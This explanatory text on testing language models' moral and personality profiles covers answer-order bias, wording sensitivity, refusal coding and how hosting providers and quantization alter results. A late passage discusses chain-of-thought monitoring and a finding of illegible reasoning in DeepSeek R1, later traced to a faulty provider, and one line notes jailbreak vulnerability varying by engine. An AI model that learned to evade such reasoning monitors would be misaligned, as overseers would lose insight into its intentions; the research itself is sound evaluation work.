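Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models 29 instruments, each a scale or task measuring a single trait. Five came from a 300-item personality inventory that 20,993 people had also answered. The other 24 used questionnaires and choices between gambles to measure attitudes to risk.

On the personality inventory, they measured the correlation between F and R across respondents. It is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those with a high F have a low R, and positive if they differ mainly in bias, because F and R then rise together. Across the five traits, the correlation ran from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. The correlations in models stayed positive without the five models that gave the same number for every item.

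The share of the variation between respondents that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is this correlation. For neuroticism, ρ was +0.68 for the models and −0.82 for people, so bias accounted for 84% of the variation between models and 9% of the variation between people. Across all five traits, the share was 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people.

These percentages describe how respondents differ, not what makes up any one model's answers. A trait that all 56 models shared equally would add nothing to the trait's share. But people mostly use profiles to compare models, and most of the difference between these models came from their habits of answering.

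The habit also made the instruments look reliable. On those with few or no reverse-keyed items, Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of internal consistency, was between 0.85 and 0.96 for the models, which psychologists would normally accept as good. On balanced instruments, alpha fell to about zero, and to −0.52 on one task. Across the 29 instruments, the correlation between the proportion of reverse-keyed items and the apparent consistency was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people.

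Meyer and colleagues then scored 14 of the instruments twice, once from the forward-keyed items alone and once from the reverse-keyed items alone. The average person's profile hardly changed between the two scorings, but the models' profiles changed much more, so a researcher could change a model's apparent character just by choosing which items to include. On the study's index of bias, the average person scored 0.09, the proprietary models 0.23 and the open-weight models 0.48. Each model's bias was consistent, at least across similar instruments. Some models favored the high end of the scale and others the low end, so a general tendency to agree with the user does not explain the biases.

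### The same calculation for a dilemma

In a dilemma with two options, x is the share of runs in which the model picks A, and the midpoint is 50%. Suppose a tester gives a model a trolley dilemma 200 times. Option A saves the five people in 100 runs and spares the one person in the other 100.

| Meaning of A | Picks A | Picks B | Saves the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save five | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Spare the one | 70% | 30% | 30% |

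The preference for saving five is 50 + (80 − 70)/2, or 55%. The pull towards A is (80 + 70)/2 − 50, or 25 points.

A tester who used only the first order would have reported that the model saves the five 80% of the time, with a margin of error of about 8 points, and would probably have called it strongly utilitarian. A tester who used only the second order would have reported that it spares the one 70% of the time, with a margin of about 9 points. The balanced estimate is that the model saves the five 55% of the time, with a margin of about 6 points. That range, 49% to 61%, includes 50%, so the model may have no preference in this dilemma.

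The calculation treats the habit as a fixed number of points, which cannot hold when a model is nearly certain. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found that changing the answer format moved choices most where a model was close to a tie and hardly at all where it was decided. A curve of this form fits that pattern:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± h)/s))

P is the probability of choosing an option, θ is now the model's leaning towards it (with 0 as a tie), h is the push from the answer format, and s sets how gradually the choices change as the leaning grows. The sign is plus when the format favours the option and minus when it favours the other. The curve fitted to the trolley example can also be applied to an easier dilemma, in which the model would save the five 98% of the time without the push. There, the same push moves the rate only between about 94% and 99%. A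 test full of easy dilemmas can therefore hide a model's bias.

### When averaging makes a habit look like neutrality

Averaging the two orders keeps the habit out of the preference score, but it can make a model look neutral when it has not engaged with the dilemma. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) tested nine models on 18 value dilemmas in Korean, presenting each dilemma 20 times in each order. In one dilemma about fairness, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 20 times in both orders. Its preference score was therefore 50%, the same as for a model that weighs the two sides evenly. Its bias was 50 points towards B, the largest possible, so reporting both numbers would have revealed the problem.

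Won and colleagues call a dilemma locked if a model's most common letter is the same in both orders of the options. DeepSeek V4 Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas, Opus 4.8 on 11, Claude Sonnet 5 on nine and GPT-5.5 on none. A model with no preference and no habit would appear locked on about six by chance, so Sonnet 5's nine are weak evidence of a habit. The counts also depended on the set-up, since DeepSeek and Opus 4.8 were each locked on only four with direct access to the models and reasoning switched on.

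### What carries over to the frontier models of 2026

The 81–90% figure should not be applied to a frontier model's dilemma profile. Of the 56 models Meyer and colleagues tested, 46 were open-weight, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The other ten were proprietary, too few for separate statistical tests. They showed less bias than the open-weight models, about as much as a typical person on agreeableness and conscientiousness and roughly twice as much on openness and extraversion. The study also used questionnaires and risk tasks, not moral dilemmas, and an item such as "I like to go to parties" may not measure anything in a language model.

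Huang's evidence is more directly relevant. Huang tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 moral dilemmas, in 23 configurations with different reasoning settings. Most of the dilemmas come from a study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, models in that study showed strong yes–no biases and human participants did not. All 23 of Huang's configurations had at least one measurable bias, but the kind and size varied widely.

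On Huang's scale, where 1 is the largest possible pull, the 25-point pull in the trolley example would be 0.50. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had a pull of 0.91, mostly towards the word "no" and partly towards whichever answer came last. Turning reasoning on reduced this pull by 0.70. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at its maximum reasoning setting. Mikaelson and colleagues found that option order made no difference to three of four recent models in one gamble.

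GPT-5.6 Luna shows how a simple check can miss a bias. When Huang changed "approve" to "oppose" in yes–no questions, Luna's answers shifted almost exactly as they should, leaving an apparent bias of only 0.08. But answering "yes" means both choosing a word and endorsing a proposal, so a tendency to endorse can cancel out a tendency to avoid the word. When neutral labels such as A and B replaced "yes" and "no", Luna had a bias of 0.42 towards endorsing whatever the question proposed. This bias fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero, when Huang rewrote the whole question instead of changing one verb.

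There is also evidence that models differ in more than their habits of answering. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, analysed models' ratings of words on 14 scales, including morality. After they separated out what the models agreed on and each model's general tendency to rate high or low, patterns specific to individual models still explained 4.8–34.0% of the variation. Rating words differs greatly from choosing between values, but Huang's results on dilemmas are also encouraging. Estimates of a model's stance from its free-text answers had a median correlation of 0.87 with estimates from numerical ratings and with estimates from balanced choices. For frontier models, then, response bias looks like an error that testers can measure and largely correct, as long as they measure it separately for each model and setting.

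### Balancing the options and recording refusals

The first step is to balance the options, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) does by presenting every pair of situations in both orders. If A always comes first, swapping the two actions balances label and position together but cannot show which of them affects the model's choice. Varying them separately takes four versions of each dilemma. When Oh and Demberg swapped only the labels, Mistral 7B changed its choice in 10% of the dilemmas, but when they swapped the scenarios and left the labels in place, it changed its choice in 78%. This difference fits a habit of choosing by position, although Oh and Demberg attribute it to the label.

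Next, the tester reverses the question, for example by asking which action the model would reject instead of which it would take. This doubles the four versions to eight. For yes–no questions, the tester should also try neutral labels in place of "yes" and "no". The tester can also check the results by having the model state its decision in its own words and a second model classify it. In Huang's study, 97.5% of such answers committed to one course of action, and two judge models from different families never assigned the same committed answer to opposite sides.

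Refusals need a separate category. Oh and Demberg discarded answers such as "I cannot choose between the two cases", although they thought them good answers in principle. Won and colleagues first used software that counted an A or B anywhere in a reply as a choice. In one dilemma, 26 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 40 replies were refusals or hedges, such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B", and the software counted them as choices, which made the model look locked. Their stricter rule counts a reply as a choice only if it begins with one of the letters. Refusals can also be mistaken for a moral stance, as they were in the trolley replication.

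A tester can record each run as a choice of one action, a choice of the other, a statement that the options are equal or that it depends, a refusal, or a technical failure, and keep the original text. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) offers models "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as explicit answers. Suppose that in 100 runs a model saves the five 60 times, spares the one 20 times and refuses 20 times. It saves the five in 75% of its choices but in 60% of all runs, and if it had never refused, the rate could have been anywhere from 60% to 80%. The tester should report refusals separately for each order of the options, because if a model refuses more often in one order, its remaining choices in the two orders are no longer comparable.

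The published profile then lists the bias next to the preference. For the trolley example, the entry would read "saves the five in 55% of runs (49–61%), 25-point bias towards A, no refusals in 200 runs."

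## Varying the wording, the format and the conversation

Balancing the options removes the effect of an answering habit, but the tester has still worded each dilemma only one way. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, the trolley replication by Johannes Himmelreich, shows how much a profile can depend on that wording.

### Four wordings of two dilemmas

In March 2026, Himmelreich put the trolley and footbridge dilemmas to four OpenAI models, two of which (o3-mini and o3) are reasoning models. The original trolley prompt names the problem and includes the question "Should I pull the lever?" with an instruction to answer yes or no. The second wording changes "Yes or No" to "No or Yes". The third describes the scene without naming the problem, and in the fourth the question is whether pulling the lever is morally permissible. The footbridge prompts follow the same plan. Each model answered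 each wording 100 times, and the table gives the percentage of runs in which it said yes to sacrificing one person for five.

| Dilemma and model | Original | Order reversed | Scene described | "Permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Trolley, GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3 | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
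| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge, o3-mini | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| Footbridge, o3 | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

GPT-4o said yes in 14% of runs, down from 30% with the same prompt nine days earlier. It said no in only 17%, refused in 21% and gave no clear answer in 48%, so the low share of yes answers is weak evidence of a reluctance to sacrifice one person for five. Himmelreich thinks the request for advice, "Should I", triggers safety refusals. But the wording that describes the scene changed only the opening and still asked for advice, and GPT-4o said yes all 100 times. The refusals seem to depend on both the request for advice and the bare name of a famous problem.

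The rise from 14% to 100% is also better evidence of sensitivity to wording than the rise from 14% to 99%. "Permissible" and "should" differ in meaning, since a person can think an act is allowed without recommending it. GPT-4o-mini's footbridge answers fit that position, with 92% for "permissible" and at most 7% for the other wordings. However, the model also said yes to a version of the trolley prompt in which "yes" and "no" had swapped meanings, so it may not have been following the question.

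On the footbridge dilemma, GPT-4o never endorsed pushing the bystander, whatever the wording. For o3-mini, describing the scene cut refusals from 86% to zero and raised the share of yes answers from 2% to 71%. All four models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But GPT-4o was steady on this dilemma and swung by 86 points on the other, so a tester can't assume that a model will be as sensitive to wording on one dilemma as on another.

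### Labels, punctuation and question order

Some changes, such as a new label, a different order of options or a synonym, leave the dilemma itself the same. If a model's choices change with them, those choices depend on something other than the values in the dilemma. Other changes alter something a sensible adviser might consider, such as who is asking, what is at stake or the adviser's assigned role. A tester should measure the effects of the two kinds separately, because a changed answer is evidence against a stable disposition only if the answer should have stayed the same.

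Oh and Demberg wrote 16 prompts for each of their driving dilemmas by combining two sets of labels with eight templates. For Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the four open models they tested this way, using a new separator between the instructions and the options changed about 11% of choices, as did turning the instruction into a question. Replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with letters changed 20%. The model made the same choice under all 16 prompts in only 12.61% of the dilemmas, and the other three models did so in 0% to 1.28%.

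Agreement across 16 prompts is a strict standard. A model with a 10% chance of changing its answer on each new prompt, independently of the others, would give 16 identical answers in only about a fifth of dilemmas. The models ran at a temperature of 0.6, so part of the 11% may be sampling noise. Repeating the original prompt would have measured that noise.

Oh and Demberg included a control in which one option killed people and the other killed nobody. Llama 3.1 70B spared the people 99% of the time with the "Case" labels and 94% of the time with letters, so it had understood the task. On the real dilemmas, it was most consistent about saving more lives and saving humans over pets. Format seems to influence the model most when it has no strong preference.

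In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) describe PERSIST, a study of how question order, paraphrasing, reasoning and conversation history affect models' answers to personality questionnaires. They collected more than two million responses from 25 open models. They put the questions in 250 random orders, keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation. Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. A model that answered 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth would have a standard deviation of 0.3.

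The researchers also wrote 100 paraphrases of each question. The paraphrases added significantly to the variation from reordering in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but not in the 19 smaller ones. Keeping the earlier questions and answers in the conversation made the four larger models more consistent and the 19 smaller ones less consistent. The correlation between a model's size and the change in its variability was −0.51.

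Reasoning increased variability, apparently because models wrote different justifications on different runs and so reached different answers. This conflicts with some of the evidence on dilemmas. Huang found much less bias in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning on, and Himmelreich's two reasoning models hardly changed their answers to the trolley problem, though their answers to the footbridge problem varied widely. Perhaps reasoning makes answers more consistent when one rule settles the question, but less consistent when a model can argue either way.

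Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour. A spread of 0.3 points is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, and ratings of statements such as "Is talkative" may vary for reasons that do not affect responses to dilemmas.

### Who tells the story and who is asking

Everyday dilemmas contain more details that might reasonably matter. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways, and the researchers counted how often the verdict on a rewrite differed from the majority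 verdict over three runs of the original.

Trivial edits, such as an added sentence about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. The researchers treat this as noise because, on average, the models gave differing verdicts across three runs on 8.3% of the original posts. This comparison overstates the role of noise, because a post counts towards the 8.3% if any of its three runs differs, whereas a verdict counts as changed only if one new run differs from the majority, which happens less often by chance. Even by the researchers' measure, trivial edits changed 7.3% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, nearly twice its noise level of 3.9%. Trivial edits therefore probably have a small real effect.

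The study's best-known figure, that a change of viewpoint altered 24.3% of verdicts, is an average over two rewrites, only one of which changed the viewpoint. That rewrite told the story in the third person and altered 27.3% of verdicts. The other kept the first person but removed the forum's own language, ending the post with "Am I at fault?" instead of the forum's usual question, and altered 21.3%. Since the third-person version also removed that language, most of the effect seems to come from removing the forum's conventions rather than from changing who tells the story.

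van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the instructions without touching the story. Asking for an explanation before the verdict altered 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions into the system prompt altered 22.5%. These rates come from 100 posts that the researchers chose so that four verdicts appeared equally often. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were by far the most stable, so the rates would probably be lower on an ordinary mix of posts. The models also differed a good deal. Moving the instructions altered 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude's.

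A third group of rewrites added remarks that could count as evidence, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", and changed 10.8% of verdicts. In one post, the narrator questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, three of the four models went from blaming no one to blaming him. The facts were the same, but a human reader might also think less of a narrator who shows no doubt, so it would be unfair to count every such change as instability.

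The same caution applies to assigned roles. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBENCH*, gave models a personality questionnaire after telling them, for instance, that they were in a bar or had just lost their job. Scores were stable over five trials without such a setting, but adding one raised some of Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores by up to 10 points on scales with a maximum of 60. A model told that it has lost its job is playing a part, and its ordinary answers may be as stable as before. AutoGen, a software framework for building AI agents, gave a more worrying result. When it ran on GPT-4o-mini, its conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points in several places where the score of GPT-4o-mini alone usually fell by about 2. The underlying model and the settings were the same, so the software around the model must account for most of the drop.

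### Long conversations and other languages

A dilemma test usually starts a new conversation for every prompt, but people often ask for advice after a long exchange. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas and unsafe requests, had them debate another model for ten rounds, and then asked again. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions, and Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9%. Because the opponent was trying to persuade the model, these figures measure openness to argument as much as drift. The shifts were smaller without an opponent. On political questions, GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its positions after reading long texts and 1.7% after doing its own research.

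Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, found drift in conversations where nobody was arguing. They copied a real coding session of 1,242 turns at 12 points and put short, unrelated questions to each copy, so that the questions could not affect the session. When asked for its favourite programming language, a model typically replied that it had no preferences after meaningless text of the same length, but might choose Python after the real session. Seventeen of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session on a scale from 0 to 3 for how closely a reply kept to the usual assistant manner. The change often appeared by the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily. One short reminder reversed it in nearly all the models. The scale doesn't measure values, so we don't know whether choices in dilemmas would drift in the same way. A tester can find out by giving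 some of the dilemmas at the end of a long, unrelated conversation.

Language is another condition that most tests hold fixed. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ONE MODEL, MANY MORALS*, compared the judgements of 13 open models with those of native speakers of six languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English and 0.32 in Hindi. This gap doesn't measure how often the models changed their answers, because Hindi speakers may have judged the dilemmas differently from English speakers. But the models also scored highest in English on translated dilemmas that kept their original English labels, so some answers must have changed with the language. Either a weaker grasp of the other languages or a difference in values could explain this.

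### Whether sensitivity rules out personality

Oh and Demberg argue from results like these that models are fundamentally different from people. People's values, they say, reflect deeply held beliefs, which small changes in a question would not substantially affect. On this view, a system whose choices depend on a bracket or a question mark has no moral preferences to measure, and calling its profile a personality would be a mistake.

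Psychologists have faced a similar problem with people, whose behaviour also varies a great deal between situations. *Beyond Static Personas* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda's 1995 answer that personality shows itself in consistent links between situations and behaviour. Suppose one child lashes out when other children tease him but stays calm when an adult scolds him, and another child does the reverse. They may be equally aggressive on average, and neither behaves consistently across situations, but anyone who knows them can predict what each will do. On this account, a recurring pattern of "if this situation, then that response" is itself a trait.

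The reply applies only to differences between situations that are relevant to the choice. A model that always picks the second option when the options have letters also shows a recurring pattern, but this is a habit of answering, not a moral trait. Sensitivity to labels and punctuation therefore still counts against a model. But sensitivity to who is asking might be part of its character, as with the five models that Mikaelson and colleagues found to be more cautious with a human's tokens than with their own or another AI's.

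Wei and colleagues looked for if–then patterns inside two models with 8 billion parameters each. The artificial neurons that responded to personality prompts behaved similarly for questions on the same topic and differently across topics. This is weak evidence of a trait, because any competent model has to distinguish topics.

### Testing whether a shift recurs

The two views imply different results on new dilemmas. If a model's shifts are noise, knowing how it shifted on 20 dilemmas will not help predict its shifts on the next 20. If they form an if–then pattern, the model should shift in the same direction and by a similar amount on the new dilemmas.

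Suppose a tester writes 40 conflicts between honesty and loyalty in two versions. In one, the user asks about their own conduct, and in the other, about a friend's. With pⱼ as the share of runs in which the model takes the honest option in dilemma j, the shift is:

dⱼ = pⱼ(friend) − pⱼ(self)

In the first 20 dilemmas, the average shift is −20 points. The tester records this as a forecast and runs the other 20. If the average is again close to −20 and at least 15 of the 20 dilemmas shift downwards, chance is a poor explanation, since 20 coin tosses give 15 or more heads only about 2% of the time. If the new shifts scatter around zero, the pattern has not replicated.

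The shift also has to differ from that of other models, or it describes language models in general. Across all their changes to the instructions, van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted 1,715 verdicts that changed from blaming the narrator to clearing them and only 395 that changed the other way. This is a strong tendency, but the count pools four models, so it doesn't show whether they differ. The models did show some signs of individual patterns when the posts were rewritten. GPT-4.1 moved from blaming no one towards blaming the other party, while DeepSeek V3 moved towards blaming everyone.

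Himmelreich's results show why two dilemmas are too few. GPT-4o's 86-point shift on the trolley problem did not recur on the footbridge dilemma, the only other one. GPT-4o-mini shifted on the footbridge dilemma, but the same shift could not have appeared on the trolley problem, where its answer was already yes every time.

*Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a proper test. The researchers gave nine open models 3,200 scenarios and measured 20 tendencies, such as financial risk-taking and modesty. The model's role was to make a first-person decision in some scenarios, to give advice on daily life or on a task in others, and to carry out a task in the rest. When the researchers split the scenarios for one role into halves, a model's two profiles had an average correlation of 0.93. The average correlation was 0.76 between profiles from different roles, and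 only 0.63 between first-person decisions and tasks.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how well the shift between two roles would recur. If each profile has reliability r, the two correlate at c, and their scores are about equally spread out, the reliability of the difference between them is:

(r − c) / (1 − c)

Liu and colleagues put the reliability of a full profile at 0.963. With c at 0.76, the reliability of the shift is about 0.85, so a new set of scenarios should produce much the same shift. This supports the if–then account over the view that context merely adds noise. It does not yet show individuality, because the shift may come partly from how the researchers wrote the scenarios for each role, and all nine models would share that part. A better design would put the same conflicts in every role and subtract the average shift across models.

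Some tendencies may pass this test while others fail. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared how 11 models behaved on a task when a questionnaire came earlier in the same conversation and when the task had its own conversation. Implicit bias was almost identical in both conditions and honesty was partly consistent, but sycophancy (going along with others' views) tended to reverse. A tester should therefore check each value separately rather than declare a whole profile stable.

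### Writing, checking and reporting variants

Before running the test, the tester lists the planned changes and decides which should not affect the model's choice. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to call a change meaningful after seeing that it had an effect. The table gives a starting point.

| Change | Should the choice stay the same? |
|---|---|
| Labels, order of options, punctuation, synonyms | Yes |
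| An irrelevant detail, such as the weather | Yes |
| Position of the instructions, or an explanation before the choice | Yes |
| Translation | Yes, unless customs differ between the communities |
| First person to third person | Usually, but the model may infer different motives |
| "Should I" to "Is it permissible" | No, because the question is different |
| Who asks, what is at stake, other people's opinions, an assigned role | Not necessarily |

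The rest of the procedure has four steps.

1. Change one thing at a time. If a language model writes the variants, it should not be one of the models under test. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva excluded Gemini 2.5 Flash for this reason.

2. Ask two people who have not seen the results to compare each variant with the original. They check that the available actions, the people affected, the consequences, the known facts and the question are all the same, and the tester rewrites any variant that either of them rejects. In the Reddit study, two reviewers read 100 rewrites and agreed that every one preserved the conflict, while 94% passed all five of the study's checks.

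3. Run the original again alongside the variants, with the same number of runs and with the options balanced throughout. The repeats show how many choices change when the wording does not. A few easy cases with an obvious answer, like Oh and Demberg's control, show whether a variant has confused the model.

4. Report the mean over the equivalent wordings, the spread and the worst case, which is the wording least favourable to the claim. Results for changes that may matter belong in a separate part of the report, one condition at a time.

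Suppose a model takes the honest option in 74%, 70%, 68%, 66% and 52% of 40 dilemmas under five equivalent wordings. The mean is 66% and the standard deviation is about 8 points. A claim that the model leans towards honesty has to hold under the wording with the lowest result. This claim does not, because 52% has a margin of error of about 15 points on either side, a range that includes 50%. The tester should run that wording again, since the lowest of several results is often low partly by chance. The tester should also report the number of wordings with the lowest result, because the lowest of 20 will usually be lower than the lowest of five.

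As with repeated runs, changes in the choices on individual dilemmas can cancel out in the average, so the tester should also publish how many choices changed and in which direction.

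## Comparing developers and the services that host their models

Testers control the wording of a dilemma, but they usually send it to a company's servers, and the company decides how to run the model. A profile that stays the same when the dilemmas are reworded may still depend on those decisions.

Researchers who report that a result holds "across providers" may have run the same weights on several services, which shows whether the profile belongs to the model or only to one installation of it. Or they may have run models from several developers, which shows whether the profile distinguishes a model or is common to all of them. Suppose an open-weight model takes the honest option in 70% of dilemmas on each of three services, and models from seven other developers also take it about 70% of the time. The rate belongs to the model but doesn't distinguish it from the others.

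### What a provider can change

An open-weight model may have many hosts. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, counted 29 providers on one platform in late 2025, and 24 of them offered at least one DeepSeek model. They argue that what users reach is a "service object", which depends on the provider and the date as well as the model. A provider can change at least seven things:

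- Numerical precision. Storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 saves memory and speeds up replies. This compression, known as quantization, slightly alters the weights and so the probability of each token.
- Chat template. A model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers where each speaker's turn begins. An outdated template presents that text in a form the model may not have seen in training.
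- Hidden system prompt. The provider may add instructions of its own or leave an old default in place.
- Filters. Separate software may block a prompt or a reply, so a dilemma about violence can produce a refusal that the model never wrote.
- Sampling settings and limits. The provider may ignore the temperature that the tester asked for, or cut off a reasoning model before it reaches an answer.
- Hardware and inference engine. The engine is the program that runs the model, and both it and the chips affect how the sums are rounded.
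- Routing. A routing service such as OpenRouter offers many providers through one connection and may send consecutive prompts to different ones.

Besides adding noise, routing can make a change of provider look like a change in the model. This can happen if one provider is down on the day of a second test and the service sends the prompts to another. Some dilemma tests use such services, including *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), which obtained its answers through OpenAI's own interface and OpenRouter. Pooling answers from different services by hand has the same drawback. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) collected DeepSeek R1's answers from both Microsoft's Azure and DeepSeek's own service and analyzed them as a single model.

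### How much answers vary on the same weights

In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) used OpenRouter to have eight models, hosted by 33 providers, classify sentences from British party manifestos by ideology, 100 times per sentence. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences received the same label every time. On the researchers' own hardware, at a temperature of zero, the labels were perfectly reproducible.

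A hundred identical labels is a demanding standard. If each answer had a 1% chance of departing from the usual label, only about 37% of sentences would get the same label all hundred times, so even the figure of 26% is compatible with labels that rarely change. The percentages can't be carried over to dilemmas, because the task was classifying text. Answers to dilemmas may well vary more, since dilemma writers aim for close calls. The most important finding for testers is that most of the variation in five of the eight models arose within single providers, so staying with one provider would have removed less than half of it.

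The inference engine alone can have a large effect on a model's scores. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five engines with a reference program, keeping the weights, settings and hardware fixed. It tested five models on mathematics, science, factual knowledge and coding. One reasoning model with 7 billion parameters scored 78.5% on school mathematics with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama, while the other engines stayed within 5 points of the reference. In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the highest and lowest scores were less than 6 points apart.

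These scores measure ability, where a wrong answer is easy to spot. But Ollama changed that model's answers to 27% of the mathematics questions, which is more than the drop in its score, so some answers must have changed without lowering the total. As with repeated runs, the total of a dilemma test can hide such changes. Vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat safety training is closer to the kind of behaviour a profile describes, and for the same model it varied by 8.9 points between engines. Pape and colleagues surveyed 35,000 machine-learning papers and found that researchers rarely report which engine they used.

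### Auditing providers against a reference copy

With public weights, a tester can check a provider's output directly. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, did this for five public services that host Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each service 2,000 prompts at a temperature of zero, then fed each prompt and its complete reply into their own copy of the model, which computed the scores for every position in a single pass. If zᵢ is the score that the reference copy gives to token i at one position, and c is the token that the provider returned there, the divergence at that position is:

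δ = max(zᵢ) − z_c

The divergence is zero when the provider returned the reference copy's first choice, and it grows as the returned token becomes less likely under the reference copy. The researchers averaged it over about 500,000 tokens per provider. To interpret the averages, they measured the divergence of their own copies at 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit precision.

Groq's service was close to the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's was close to the 8-bit one, as both companies advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an earlier chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence. Karvonen and colleagues stress that a high score indicates a different configuration, not necessarily a worse one. For a dilemma test, a different configuration is reason enough to investigate, because a system prompt can change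 a model's choices without making it less capable.

A service could pass an ordinary benchmark while running an altered model. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services that host OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Six ran 8-bit or "turbo" versions, which scored 9 points lower than the 16-bit versions on competition mathematics but showed no gap on quick tests of general knowledge.

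There is less evidence on how precision affects tendencies, as opposed to abilities. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, gave models economic data from past months and asked for forecasts, to see whether they drew on their memory of what happened next. Models might make more pessimistic forecasts for crisis months than for calm ones, and Jia measured how much that difference grew when the prompt included the date. With the same weights of Qwen3.6-27B, the effect was:

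| Precision | Effect of the date, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (reference) | 19.3 | 10.8 to 28.5 |
| 4-bit | 17.2 | 6.6 to 28.0 |
| 16-bit | 5.6 | −2.3 to 13.4 |

The outlier was the most precise version, which a tester would normally trust most. The size of the gap is uncertain because the 8-bit and 16-bit intervals overlap and the repeated rounds at 16 bits differed greatly. Two other measures from the same audit stayed stable at all three precisions. A change of precision may therefore change one score in a profile but not the others, so a tester has to check each score separately.

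### A published finding that depended on the provider

Some reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers hope to monitor it for signs of bad intentions. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Arun Jose (2025) reported that DeepSeek R1 and two other models often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into this text, then gave perfectly coherent final answers. The illegible text appeared to result from how these models had learned to reason.

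The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist had used R1 a great deal and seldom seen such illegible reasoning from a properly configured service. For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (April 2026), nostalgebraist reran the R1 experiment with Jose's code, changing only the provider, from Targon to Novita. The model answered 100 difficult science questions three times each, and GPT-4o graded the legibility of its reasoning. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3. No answer on Novita scored above 5, whereas the original paper had reported 29.4% above 7. Wrong answers also fell, from 40.3% to 28.8%, which suggests that Targon's installation was the faulty one.

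Both services apparently ran the model at 8-bit precision, so their labels would not have revealed the fault. Jose recalled that some providers had returned legible reasoning during the original work, but that these were the ones marked as quantized. In reply to the rerun, Jose accepted that bad inference setups had contaminated the results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its conclusions. Jose still finds some of the other experiments interesting and thinks, without much confidence, that the results for Qwen models depend less on the provider.

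All the original R1 answers in this experiment came from Targon, so a larger sample would only have described Targon's installation more precisely.

### Moral judgements by developer

Once a tester finds the same profile on several services, they can compare it with the profiles of other developers' models. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compares 21 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI using moral foundations theory, which sorts moral intuitions into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Each model rated the wrongness of 116 short scenes from 0 to 4. In one loyalty scene, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The human baseline is the average ratings that a nationally representative sample of Americans gave these scenes in an earlier survey.

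For each developer and each foundation, Kirgis averaged the model's rating minus the human rating. If a developer's models gave loyalty scenes an average of 1.2 and people gave them 1.8, the difference would be −0.6. Models generally judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. They differed most from people on loyalty, where OpenAI's models were especially lenient. When all the ratings were analyzed together, models from the same developer tended to cluster, and models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the human average than the newer and more capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

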